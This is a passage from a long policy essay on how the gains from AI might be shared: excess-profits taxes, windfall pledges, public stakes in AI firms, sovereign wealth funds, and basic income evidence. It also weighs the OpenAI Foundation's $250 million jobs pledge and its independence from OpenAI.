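An AI company can shift its profits on paper by quickly assigning its models to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. By contrast, Norway takes 78% of oil companies' profits, and they keep drilling there because the oil can't be moved. A tax on sales where customers live, such as a value-added tax, is harder to avoid because customers rarely move to escape it. But poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so they would pay proportionately more unless the government sent some of the money back to them.

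Some people would replace payroll taxes with a tax on computing power, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. This tax would be simple to collect because data centers are large and easy to find. But it would be badly targeted, since a hospital that used AI to check scans would pay as much as a company that used it to replace its staff. Revenue would also fall whenever models became more efficient, even if AI companies' profits were rising.

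### Excess profits and windfall promises

An excess-profits tax applies only to returns above a normal level. If the law treated a 10% return as normal, a company that had invested $50 billion and earned $12 billion would have $7 billion of excess profit, and a 50% rate would take $3.5 billion. The United States taxed excess profits in both world wars, and European governments imposed similar taxes on energy companies in 2022. Governments could adopt such a tax without predicting AI's effects, because it would raise a lot if a few companies became extraordinarily profitable and almost nothing if they didn't. Harry Holzer, an economist on the AI workforce commission that the American Enterprise Institute runs with the Urban Institute, told The New York Times that if tech companies began making huge profits, "there might be an excess-profits way of dealing with that".

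A tax on AI gains could do the most harm to risky investments. Suppose investors put $10 billion into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail and the tenth returns $150 billion, for an overall profit of $50 billion. A tax on half of the winner's $140 billion gain would take $70 billion and leave the investors with $80 billion, which is $20 billion less than they invested. The government could fix this by also refunding half of the $90 billion they lost on the failures. They would then have $125 billion, and the government would have taken half of the overall profit. Refunds for losses on failed AI companies would be hard to defend politically, but a tax without them could stop people from funding new rivals to the leading companies.

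Companies could also understate their excess profits by exaggerating their investments or overpaying their foreign subsidiaries. Basing the tax on the profits companies report to shareholders would limit this, because executives rarely want shareholders to see their company as unprofitable.

A voluntary version needs no new tax. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reach an extraordinary level. A company might promise 20% of any profit above 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion. If it earned $2 trillion, it would owe $160 billion. No company has ever earned close to that much, so the promise costs very little today, and a company may be willing to make it because it will probably never have to pay.

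OpenAI's own history is a reason for caution about promises to share future profits. When it set up its for-profit business in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with everything above the cap going to the nonprofit. The 2025 recapitalization removed the caps and gave the nonprofit shares and a warrant in exchange. These may turn out to be worth more, but the companies and investors behind such a promise evidently can renegotiate it when the windfall begins to look likely. A promise would be stronger if it were a contract that a government or another outside body could enforce in court, and stronger still if the company handed over shares at the start.

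### Public stakes in AI companies

A public fund that held shares in AI companies could benefit from their rising value before they owed any profit tax. AI companies are "cash-hungry, with uncertain prospects" (Fortune, 2026), so a company may owe no profit tax for years while its founders and investors become extremely rich. It could still give shares to the fund, because issuing them would not require any cash. If a company with 100 million shares issued another 100 million to the fund, the fund would own half of the company, and someone who had owned 10% would own 5%.

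OpenAI, the company, proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in AI developers and businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a summary of the paper, also lists higher taxes on capital and benefits that don't depend on having an employer. The company called its proposals "early and exploratory" on the web page that introduced them, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Some critics thought the paper was a cover for "regulatory nihilism" (Fortune, 2026).

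Sam Altman had offered the Trump administration shares in OpenAI the year before. According to Semafor, he imagined a cross between Alaska's oil fund and Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. In July 2026 the Financial Times put the offer at 5% of the company, which Tom's Hardware calculated would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress.

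President Donald Trump was enthusiastic about a public stake, telling reporters in June that it "would make 'em rich", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). He has discussed voluntary deals with AI companies, which would have precedents. The administration had already taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, by the American Action Forum's count. The best known is a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which the administration bought with money left over from a grant program, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

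Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times as much as Altman offered, and would make it mandatory. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*). A company with other businesses would have to split off its AI business first. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that hurt the public, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress. Mollenkamp thought the bill was unlikely to become law, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

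In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that humanity should benefit from the wealth AI creates because AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity". This is a good argument for sharing the gains, but not for setting the share at 50%. It is also a reason not to limit the fund's payments to Americans, since people everywhere wrote the books and websites that AI companies used for training. If the fund divided $350 billion a year among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43 a year.

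The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz propose a more modest version, in which "systemically important" AI companies would pay a new tax in stock to a publicly managed trust with only limited powers over the companies, according to Avi-Yonah (2026).

Owning AI companies could make a government worse at regulating them. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest in whether OpenAI could release a model. If officials held back a dangerous model and the delay cut the company's $852 billion value by 10%, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $4 billion, and one with a 50% stake about $43 billion. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) makes a similar objection to tying the public interest to corporate profits, though it doesn't oppose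 public ownership outright. The government might also be tempted to protect the companies it owned from new competitors.

An independent trust with nonvoting shares would reduce this conflict, especially if it gradually sold the shares and diversified its investments. This arrangement fits Altman's plan better than Sanders's, because Sanders wants the public to control AI companies as well as profit from them. His commission might well slow a dangerous project that private owners would have rushed, but its members would also know that every household's dividend depended on the share price.

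David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned of nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Supporters can reply that a one-time tax on existing shares can't undo past investments, but it could still discourage investment in new AI companies unless investors believed that Congress would never repeat it. A company nearing $200 million in sales would also have a strong incentive to stop growing, split in two or move abroad. Companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

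### Tax rates that follow an indicator

Nobody knows whether the labor share will fall, or how far. Siddarth and Zaremba suggest automatic formulas that legislators could adopt now and that would raise taxes or dividends only if the labor share fell.

In an economy with $100 billion of income, a government might tax wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. If the labor share is 60%, the government collects $18 billion from wages and $6 billion from capital, or $24 billion in all. If the labor share falls to 50%, revenue drops to $22.5 billion. Raising the capital tax rate by 0.3 percentage points for each point the labor share falls would bring the rate to 18%. The government would then collect $9 billion from capital, returning total revenue to $24 billion. If the rate rose by 0.5 points for each point instead, it would reach 20% and raise another $1 billion, which the government could pay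 out as a dividend.

Setting the tax rule in advance would let companies and investors know it before they made their decisions, and legislators wouldn't have to agree on a new tax in the middle of a crisis. OpenAI similarly wants cash benefits, training and wage insurance to expand automatically when disruption from AI passes a set threshold. A gradual formula is probably safer than a threshold, because a small error in the statistics would change a tax rate slightly instead of switching a whole program on or off.

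The labor share is an awkward indicator, though. It moves for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a recession that cuts profits faster than wages. Statisticians revise it for years afterward, and business owners can often choose whether to call their income pay or profit. A three-year average and a limit on yearly changes in the rate would help with the first two problems. Neither would stop a legislature from ignoring the formula, as Alaska's has done.

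### How Norway and Alaska manage their funds

Norway's fund, the largest in the world, held about $2.1 trillion at the end of 2025, or roughly $375,000 for each Norwegian. The money first came from taxes on oil companies and the state's share of oil and gas production, but investment returns now make up more than half of it. Parliament sets the rules, the finance ministry supervises the fund, and a branch of the central bank invests it. The bank buys small stakes in thousands of companies, all outside Norway, so the fund doesn't depend on the Norwegian economy and its managers don't have to choose between local businesses.

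The Norwegian government aims to spend, on average, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which it estimates at 3% a year. If prices rise by 2% and the fund earns 5%, the government can spend 3% of the fund without reducing its purchasing power. The money pays for about a quarter of the national budget. Norwegians benefit through public services and lower taxes, not direct payments.

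Alaska sends residents checks from a state fund built on mineral royalties. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of those royalties into the fund, which was worth roughly $85 billion in late 2025. The governor appoints the six trustees who oversee the corporation that invests it. Under the constitution, legislators can spend only the fund's earnings, and since 2018 a state law has limited annual withdrawals to about 5% of the fund's average value over several years.

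At first the withdrawals paid for little except the dividend. Then oil revenue fell, and Alaska, which has no state income tax or general sales tax, began using the fund to pay for public services. The 2025 dividend was $1,000 per person, though the formula still in state law would have paid well over $3,000. The state supreme court ruled in 2017 that legislators could set the amount each year. Alaskans' claim on the fund has proved less durable than it looked, even though the dividend is very popular.

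Norway and Alaska were saving surpluses, which Prospect describes as the usual purpose of a sovereign wealth fund. The US government has no surplus and borrowed about $1.8 trillion in fiscal 2025. If it bought AI shares, it would in effect be investing borrowed money, and would gain only if the shares earned more than the interest. It could avoid borrowing to buy shares by taking them as gifts or taxes, but it could also sell those shares to reduce its debt. An AI fund would also be much less diversified than Norway's. The Congressional Research Service notes that investors overbuilt canals, railways and the early internet before prices collapsed, and that AI investment could follow the same pattern.

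### How large a fund would have to be

If the OpenAI Foundation could invest all of its $167 billion at a 3% real return, it would earn about $5 billion a year, or about $15 for each US resident. A fund would need about $11 trillion to pay $1,000 a year to each of 340 million people. The table applies the same 3% return to the proposed sums. The Fulcrum's $800 billion estimate assumes that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would match OpenAI's 5%.

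| Source of the fund | Size | Yearly payment per US resident at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $4 |
| Everything the OpenAI Foundation holds | $167 billion | $15 |
| 5% of OpenAI and five other companies | $800 billion | $71 |
| Sanders's 50% tax | $7 trillion | $618 |
| Fund needed for $1,000 each | $11.3 trillion | $1,000 |

Altman's offer would make very little difference to anyone's income unless AI companies became many times more valuable. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, or a single payment of about $176 per person.

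Sanders's office promises more than $1,000 per person from a $7 trillion fund because it assumes the fund would pay out 5% a year. The fund could sustain those payments if AI companies kept growing quickly. But fast-growing companies seldom pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell about $350 billion of stock in the first year. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, the public's 50% stake would fall to about 30% after ten years, and the public would lose much of the control that Sanders wants it to have.

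His office also says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. This is misleading because, although the government wouldn't lose money it had spent, the fund would shrink along with the companies. If share prices halved, the dividend would too, possibly during the same recession that put people out of work.

### What happens when people get cash

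Giving everyone cash is the simplest way to pay out the money. Recipients don't have to prove that AI took their jobs, and they can spend the money on whatever they need most. But paying $1,000 a month to every US resident would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, or 12% of the economy that Korinek and colleagues project for 2030 without AI. A fund earning 3% would need $136 trillion to cover that, so the money would have to come mostly from taxes. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the payments would take a little over a third of the extra $11 trillion that AI produces.

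Many people also worry that recipients would stop working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this in Alaska, where residents of all ages have been eligible for the dividend since 1982. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment figures had resembled Alaska's before the first payment. The dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Jones and Marinescu think some people chose to work less, while others found work because Alaskans spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants.

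Alaska's payments, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, are too small to live on. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped fund, tested a much larger sum. From 2020 to 2023 it gave 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month with no conditions, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. It chose both groups at random from volunteers aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate incomes. Their households had been earning about $30,000 a year on average, so the larger payments equaled about 40 percent of that income.

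Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who got $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours less per week than the comparison group. They were also 2 percentage points less likely to be working and earned about $1,500 less a year. A later version of the paper raised these last two estimates to 3.9 points and about $2,000. People earned 13 to 18 cents less for every extra dollar they received, so most of the extra money still added to their income.

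Supporters had also hoped people would use the money to hold out for better jobs or learn new skills, but the researchers found no improvement in job quality and no clear increase in education, except possibly among the youngest. Recipients spent most of their extra time on leisure. They had less stress and food insecurity in the first year, but those gains later faded. Three years may be too short to risk a career change. The experiment also took place during the pandemic, which affected both groups but may have made work and training harder to arrange.

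Based on these studies, a modest dividend is unlikely to cause large numbers of people to quit their jobs. The studies are weaker evidence about the effects of a basic income in an economy transformed by AI. The Texas and Illinois payments were temporary and went to too few people in each place to affect local wages or rents. If everyone in a city got $1,000 a month, landlords might take some of it by raising rents. On the other hand, a small fall in people's willingness to work would matter much less if employers needed fewer workers anyway.

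The leaders of RAISE US, including Gina Raimondo, oppose a universal basic income for a different reason. They emphasize that work gives people more than wages, and they want to help people into new jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Many people want that too, and the approach suits a world where new jobs appear, but it isn't much of an answer if they don't. Jack Malde, who was leaving the Bipartisan Policy Center for the Windfall Trust, a think tank concerned with AI, said that long-term income support might be necessary even if retraining improved. The two positions can be combined, because most people who received a dividend of a few thousand dollars a year would still want a job.

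### Accounts, services, jobs and computing power

A government could give people investments instead of cash. Trump Accounts already do this for children born from 2025 to 2028, who get $1,000 from the Treasury to invest in American stocks. People who own shares gain directly if profits rise at the expense of wages, and a future legislature would find it harder to take away an account in someone's name than to cut a cash payment. But $1,000 growing at 5% a year would be worth only about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, while a family that could afford to add the maximum of $5,000 a year would have more than $140,000. Accounts like these could therefore widen the wealth gap unless the government put more money into poorer children's accounts. Accounts for children also don't help workers who lose their jobs now.

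Public services can do more for people with large needs than an equal payment to everyone. Giving every American $1,000 a year would cost $340 billion. The same money could pay for childcare for every child under five, at about $13,000 each, with around $100 billion left over. People without young children would get nothing directly, and parents who preferred to stay at home might rather have the money. Services are most attractive where people can't easily insure themselves or shop around, as with emergency health care. Cash is better where people's needs differ and they can judge quality for themselves.

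A job guarantee, under which the government offers paid work to anyone who wants it, would address Raimondo's concern more directly. The Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl began trying this in 2020, offering a job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that long-term unemployment there almost disappeared. Participants had higher and more secure incomes, more structure to their days and more contact with other people. However, only about a hundred people were eligible, so local staff could find or create suitable work for each of them. This would be far harder for ten million displaced office workers, especially if AI could do many of the same tasks more cheaply. The most likely jobs are in care, teaching assistance and environmental work, because people may prefer a human carer even when a machine is adequate.

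OpenAI's policy paper also proposes a "Right to AI", meaning affordable access and training for everyone. In 2024 Altman went further and suggested giving each person a share of computing power to use, sell or donate. If computing power does most of the economy's work, owning some of it could provide income to replace part of a lost wage, as owning land did for farmers. But most people have no use for a large amount of computing power. If they could sell their share, their income from it would rise and fall with the price of computing. Without the right to sell, the benefit would go mainly to people with the skills and capital to run a business on it. OpenAI also sells AI, so governments that adopted its plan might become some of its largest customers. Like a public library, a public right to basic AI services makes sense as an addition to income, but people would still need money for rent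 and other expenses.

### What a foundation can and cannot do

Only legislatures can impose a tax, compel a company to hand over shares or guarantee a payment for the next fifty years. The OpenAI Foundation can help them avoid passing a badly designed law in a hurry. Most of the proposals are still too vague to put into practice. Fortune lists basic unanswered questions about an American AI fund, including who would choose its investments and how it would earn income from them.

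Taxes are hard to test because no donor can exempt a random half of the country's companies. Researchers can still apply a proposed excess-profits tax to the past accounts of Google, Microsoft and other large companies to show how much each would have paid. Accountants could then look for legal ways to avoid the tax. Researchers could also test a formula that links tax rates to the labor share, using the figures officials had at the time, to see how often errors that statisticians later corrected would have changed the rates. Such studies would cost little and could rule out some bad designs before a legislature voted on them.

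Payments are easier to test. The Foundation could give several thousand people either $1,000 in cash or $1,000 in shares that they couldn't sell for five years, and compare how much each group saved, how much they worked and how secure they felt. To see whether rents or wages changed, it would have to pay nearly everyone in some randomly chosen towns. Five towns of 2,000 people would cost $10 million a year at Alaska's recent rate of $1,000 per person a year, or $120 million a year at $1,000 a month.

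American law limits how much a charity can lobby for a bill but lets it publish nonpartisan analysis of one. The most useful thing a charity could give a legislator is therefore a complete package, with draft wording, an independent cost estimate and the name of an agency that has already tried out the payment system. Alaska's experience suggests that the package should also state plainly what a later legislature could take away.

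## How far $250 million goes

A wage insurance trial big enough to detect a modest effect would pay its participants about $7 million. A broad national scheme might cost $6 billion a year, so the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million would fund it for about 15 days. Whether the pledge is too small depends mostly on which the Foundation wants to fund. Siddarth and Zaremba want some of each, since they plan to "support people now" while preparing for longer-term change.

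### Workers, wealth and federal budgets

The United States has roughly 165 million workers, so the pledge comes to about $1.50 each. That is too little to help if split among everyone, but most workers won't lose their jobs to AI. US employers lay off or fire about 20 million people a year. If AI caused one in twenty of those job losses, spending the whole pledge on one year's losses would provide $250 per person, about half the average weekly unemployment payment.

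The pledge is also about 0.15% of the $167 billion the Foundation held at the end of 2025. For a household with $1 million, that would be a one-time gift of $1,500. The percentage is a fair measure of how far the Foundation is stretching itself, but it doesn't reliably predict results, which also depend on how well the money is spent.

Federal spending is the best comparison for the pledge as help for workers. The Government Accountability Office counted 43 federal employment and training programs that spent about $14 billion in fiscal 2017. At that rate, $250 million would cover six and a half days. Many of those programs serve particular groups, such as veterans. A closer comparison is the federal money that states receive to help laid-off workers, recently about $1.1 billion a year. Congress provides that money every year, and the pledge is a one-time commitment equal to about 12 weeks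 of it.

### The 5% payout rule

Critics often compare the Foundation's giving with the 5% a year that American private foundations must distribute. These foundations usually get their money from one person, family or company. The rule stops donors from taking a tax deduction and then leaving the money invested forever. The U.S. Code applies the 5% to all of a foundation's assets except those it uses directly for charitable work, then subtracts certain taxes from the result.

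Five percent of $167 billion is about $8.4 billion a year, or 33 times the pledge. Leaving out the Foundation's rights to future shares, which it can't spend, lowers the figure to $7 billion. If the Foundation's stake is now worth $220 billion, as the company's August valuation suggests, the figure rises to $11 billion.

A private foundation has until the end of the following year to distribute the money. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that misses this deadline owes a 30% tax on the shortfall, and a further 100% if it still hasn't distributed the shortfall within 90 days of a warning. If the OpenAI Foundation had been required to distribute $8.4 billion and distributed only $1 billion, the first tax would have been about $2.2 billion. However, a foundation can set money aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects.

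None of this binds the OpenAI Foundation. Some commentators speculated that the 2025 recapitalization had turned it into a private foundation, but Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it still qualifies as a public charity. If it were reclassified, it might have to sell part of its 26% stake as well as make the annual payout, because private foundations generally can't own more than 20% of a company's voting stock.

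The 5% figure is still a useful benchmark for what other rich foundations spend. Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world’s richest charities. Now what?* (2026) puts the Gates Foundation's assets at $77.6 billion, less than half of the OpenAI Foundation's. The Gates Foundation planned to spend about $9 billion in 2026, though it has had a quarter of a century to learn how to spend that much. The OpenAI Foundation approved about $1 billion in the eight months to December, a rate of $1.5 billion a year, or 0.9% of its end-2025 assets.

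### What other funders are paying

The pledge looks much larger next to what technology companies have promised for workers. Axios lists three commitments companies made at about the same time, shown here with two philanthropic efforts.

| Funder | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $50 million | Skilled trades |
| Meta | $115 million | Training that leads to a guaranteed data center job |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million, with no end date | Measurement, help for workers and sharing AI's gains |
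| Autodesk | $350 million | Preparation for "AI jobs" |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | AI in the public interest, including labor and the economy |
| RAISE US | More than $500 million by its launch | State and employer programs for workers |

These sums aren't directly comparable. Meta needs people to build and run its data centers, so its program is partly a recruitment cost. Autodesk makes design software, and its total may include products as well as cash. The RAISE US figure includes whatever the OpenAI Foundation contributed, so adding it to the foundation's pledge could count some money twice. A large budget also doesn't guarantee less disruption. Axios notes that companies like Amazon have spent more than $1 billion on retraining while speeding up automation in their warehouses.

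Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has a program with almost the same name as the Foundation's. Its Economic Futures Program began in June 2025 with research grants of up to $50,000, enough for a small study but not for a trial that pays people benefits. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation are also paying for some of the same pilots through RAISE US.

The closest philanthropic match is Humanity AI (2026), a coalition whose founding partners include the Ford and MacArthur foundations. It supports only US-based work, and labor is one of several subjects it covers. If it spent a third of its money on labor and the economy, that would be about $33 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation would spend $50 million a year if it spread its pledge over five years. Humanity AI is also starting with fairly small sums, such as the $10 million its September call offered for community-led projects across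 education, labor and the arts.

Some other funders are spreading their money over longer periods. The Gates Foundation and Ballmer Group are among the backers of a 15-year, $1 billion effort to build AI tools for public defenders, social workers and others who help people in trouble, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. That averages about $67 million a year.

The pledge is therefore one of the larger sums in its field. But outspending Google, Meta and the members of Humanity AI on workers is a low standard for the Foundation. The two companies exist to make money for shareholders, while the Foundation exists to benefit humanity and has far more wealth than any of those members.

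### How many people it could help

The table shows how many people the pledge could serve if the Foundation spent all of it on one kind of help and none on administration, at the costs found in earlier programs.

| Type of help | Cost per person | People served |
|---|---|---|
| Extra staff advice at existing job centers | $114 | 2.2 million |
| Wage insurance, at the old average payment | $5,600 | 45,000 |
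| Training like WorkAdvance | $5,000 to $7,000 | 36,000 to 50,000 |
| $1,000 a month for one year | $12,000 | 21,000 |
| Training like Year Up | $28,000 | 9,000 |
| Two years of training and benefits under Trade Adjustment Assistance | $50,000 | 5,000 |

About 5.3 million Americans received unemployment benefits in 2025. If spent on wage insurance or sectoral training, $250 million would reach fewer than 1% of that number. Job-center advice would reach more people because the government already pays for the buildings, websites and basic services, but it may mostly change who gets the jobs rather than how many people find work.

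The pledge could be a good use of charity even if it reaches few people. If the Foundation trained 42,000 people at $6,000 each and they gained as much as WorkAdvance participants did in 2018, they would together earn about $113 million more a year. Those gains would exceed the cost after a little over two years. But several million people could still lose their jobs without hearing of the program.

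### How much research it could buy

The same money goes a long way in research. This hypothetical five-year budget covers much of what the Foundation says it wants to do.

| Project | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Annual survey of AI use at work | 25,000 responses a year at $100 each | $12.5 million |
| Econ Lab staff | Five people at $450,000 a year | $11.3 million |
| Four wage insurance trials | 2,400 insured workers each, at $3,000 | $28.8 million |
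| Four training trials | 2,300 people offered a place in each, at $6,000 | $55.2 million |
| Dividends in five small towns | 10,000 people at $1,000 a year for three years | $30 million |
| 100 detailed policy designs | $500,000 each | $50 million |
| **Total** | | **$187.8 million** |

The remaining $62 million could pay for evaluators, administration and work in poorer countries. Each training trial would be large enough to detect a gain of about $1,400 a year. Each policy design would get about seven times what OpenAI, the company, paid per project in its own grants, which could cover legal drafting and independent cost estimates as well as a report.

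Research can also influence budgets much larger than the Foundation's. Suppose a $7 million wage insurance trial persuaded several states to cover 100,000 workers a year. If the governments involved had a net gain of $1,000 per worker, far less than researchers estimated for the old federal scheme, they would gain $100 million a year. But if no state acted on the results, the trial would directly benefit only the 2,400 participants who received the insurance.

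Some of the Foundation's ambitions are too expensive even as research. Paying people in those five towns $1,000 a month instead of $1,000 a year would use up the pledge in about 25 months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics costs roughly $700 million a year. The Foundation could pay to design new surveys or link existing records, but it couldn't fund permanent agencies of that kind in many countries.

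### The case for giving more, sooner

Don Howard runs the James Irvine Foundation, which supports low-income workers in California. In January 2026, four months before the pledge, he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the OpenAI Foundation's first grants were "an embarrassingly small amount of money to commit to nonprofits". Those grants came to $40.5 million, or 0.03% of its $130 billion stake in OpenAI.

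The pledge is six times as large, but the Foundation's wealth has grown too. In June, Howard estimated the stake at about $220 billion in an interview for *Can Funders Have Low-Income Workers' Backs in the AI Age?* (Scutari, 2026). By that estimate, the stake had gained $90 billion since October, which is 360 times the pledge. Irvine, which has only a few billion dollars, had just committed $185 million over seven years to a single initiative for low-income workers.

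Howard also thinks the need is greater than people realize. He told Scutari that discussion of AI tends to focus on programmers and recent graduates, but many of the most exposed workers do clerical work or customer service. Many of them are women without college degrees, and he says the country isn't ready to retrain them or support those who can't find work. About 18 million Americans have office and administrative jobs, so the pledge comes to about $14 for each of them.

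Another argument for spending quickly holds across very different futures for OpenAI. If OpenAI's shares keep rising, the Foundation can give away far more and still get richer. If the Foundation's $167 billion grew by 20% a year and it gave away 5% at the end of each year, after five years it would have given $66 billion and still have about $322 billion.

If OpenAI instead builds AI that transforms the economy, the Foundation could become extremely rich, but its money might matter less. Governments would have a much larger economy to tax, and many decisions about who shares in it might already have been made by default. A well-tested policy is most useful before those decisions are made.

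The third possibility is a crash. If the Foundation's $140.2 billion in equity lost 80% of its value, $28 billion would be left, barely enough to cover the $25 billion the Foundation has already committed to health and AI resilience. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations that includes Irvine, therefore wants the Foundation to diversify its assets.

The Foundation could spend the whole pledge tomorrow and still have more than 99.8% of its wealth invested, so it doesn't have to choose between helping people now and letting its money grow. If the shares doubled every year, $250 million left in them would become $8 billion after five years and could pay for much more help. But nobody can count on such growth, and a grant in 2031 is no use to someone who loses their home in 2027.

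### Reasons to go more slowly

The difficulty of selling OpenAI shares is a reasonable excuse for not giving away 5% a year. To raise that much, $8.4 billion, the Foundation would need a larger deal every year than the employees' $7 billion sale in August. But the difficulty doesn't explain the size of a $250 million program.

A shortage of staff is a better explanation. In late June, three months after the Foundation announced its search for an executive director, it still hadn't named one, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Zaremba's AI resilience team was still finalizing more than $130 million in grants. Giving away $8.4 billion in grants the size of those in the Foundation's second community fund would require about 27,000 grants a year. Larger grants would reduce the paperwork, but each mistake would waste more money.

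The Foundation's overall giving has grown quickly for a new grantmaker. It gave $7.6 million in 2024 and approved about $1 billion in eight months of 2026. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, started in 2014 and didn't direct more than $1 billion in a year until 2025. The Foundation can also draw on experience that most new charities lack. Inside Philanthropy notes that one of the Foundation's directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, ran the Gates Foundation for six years.

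Even with enough staff, the Foundation might struggle to find organizations that could use much more money well. The four best-known evaluations of sectoral training had a total of 6,465 participants. Spending the entire pledge on this training would require enrolling more than six times as many people, often with providers that had never offered it before. Cash and wage insurance are easier to expand because the main task is sending payments, although states would still have to check who qualifies.

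Small community groups may also be able to use more money than this argument suggests. PICO California, a network of faith and community organizers, received $450,000 from the first fund after a fairly simple application. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this "should only be the beginning". He has an interest in saying so, but larger grants to groups the Foundation has already vetted would need little extra staff time.

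The best reason to start small is that the Foundation doesn't yet know what works. Suppose a new kind of training is equally likely to produce $2 of benefit per dollar spent or nothing. Spending $250 million on it immediately would produce $250 million of benefit on average. If the Foundation first spent $10 million on a trial that revealed the answer, and spent the other $240 million only if the training worked, the average benefit would be $240 million. Half the time, the Foundation would also have $240 million left for something better. But the trial would delay the larger program by two or three years, during which most displaced workers would get no help.

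That reasoning supports a small first stage only if the trials start soon and more money follows the successful ones. Six months after the pledge, the Foundation had not announced a single Economic Futures grant or said what it would do if a trial succeeded. It could promise, for instance, to put $100 million toward state wage insurance schemes if a trial raised employment by at least four percentage points. It could also publish a schedule for its total giving, such as reaching 5% of its assets by 2028, which would give it time to hire staff and sell shares.

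## Independence from OpenAI and the timing before its share sale

A published schedule would address the criticism that the OpenAI Foundation gives too little, but not the other main criticism, that the Foundation is too close to OpenAI to be trusted with research that could hurt the company. The Foundation also made the pledge while OpenAI was preparing for its first public share sale, so it is easy to suspect that publicity was part of the purpose.

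### The filing and the delays since

On May 20, a week before the pledge, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI might file for an initial public offering (IPO) as soon as that Friday. The same day, Wang of Reuters cited a source who said the company was aiming to list as early as September. Two days earlier, OpenAI had defeated a court challenge from Elon Musk that threatened its existence.

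On June 8, 12 days after the pledge, OpenAI announced that it had given the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, a draft prospectus to review in private. OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) says only that the company had "recently submitted" the draft, so it may have filed shortly before or shortly after the pledge.

OpenAI was valued at $852 billion at the time, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By late June the company was leaning toward delaying its listing until 2027 because Altman would not accept a valuation below $1 trillion, according to a New York Times report summarized by Quartz (2026). OpenAI sought private funding instead. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that in September investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was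 worth $1.5 trillion. In November the company reportedly raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). On December 1, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027.

The pledge came very close to the filing, but timing alone doesn't show motive. In March, two months before the reports of an imminent filing, the Foundation had promised to say more about its work on jobs "in the coming weeks". But Reuters had reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was laying the groundwork for a listing, so the people who planned the March announcement could have had one in mind too. Both events also stem from the 2025 recapitalization, which gave OpenAI ordinary shares that it could list and gave the Foundation the wealth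 to make large pledges.

On June 10, two weeks after the Foundation's pledge, Anthropic announced an initial $200 million for research on AI's economic effects, according to Huamani's Associated Press report *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026). Anthropic listed its own shares in November. The timing fits an effort by both organizations to improve their reputations before a share sale, but it also fits a response to the political pressure both were under to share AI's gains. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, President Trump told reporters he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public.

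### What the Foundation could lose from its own research

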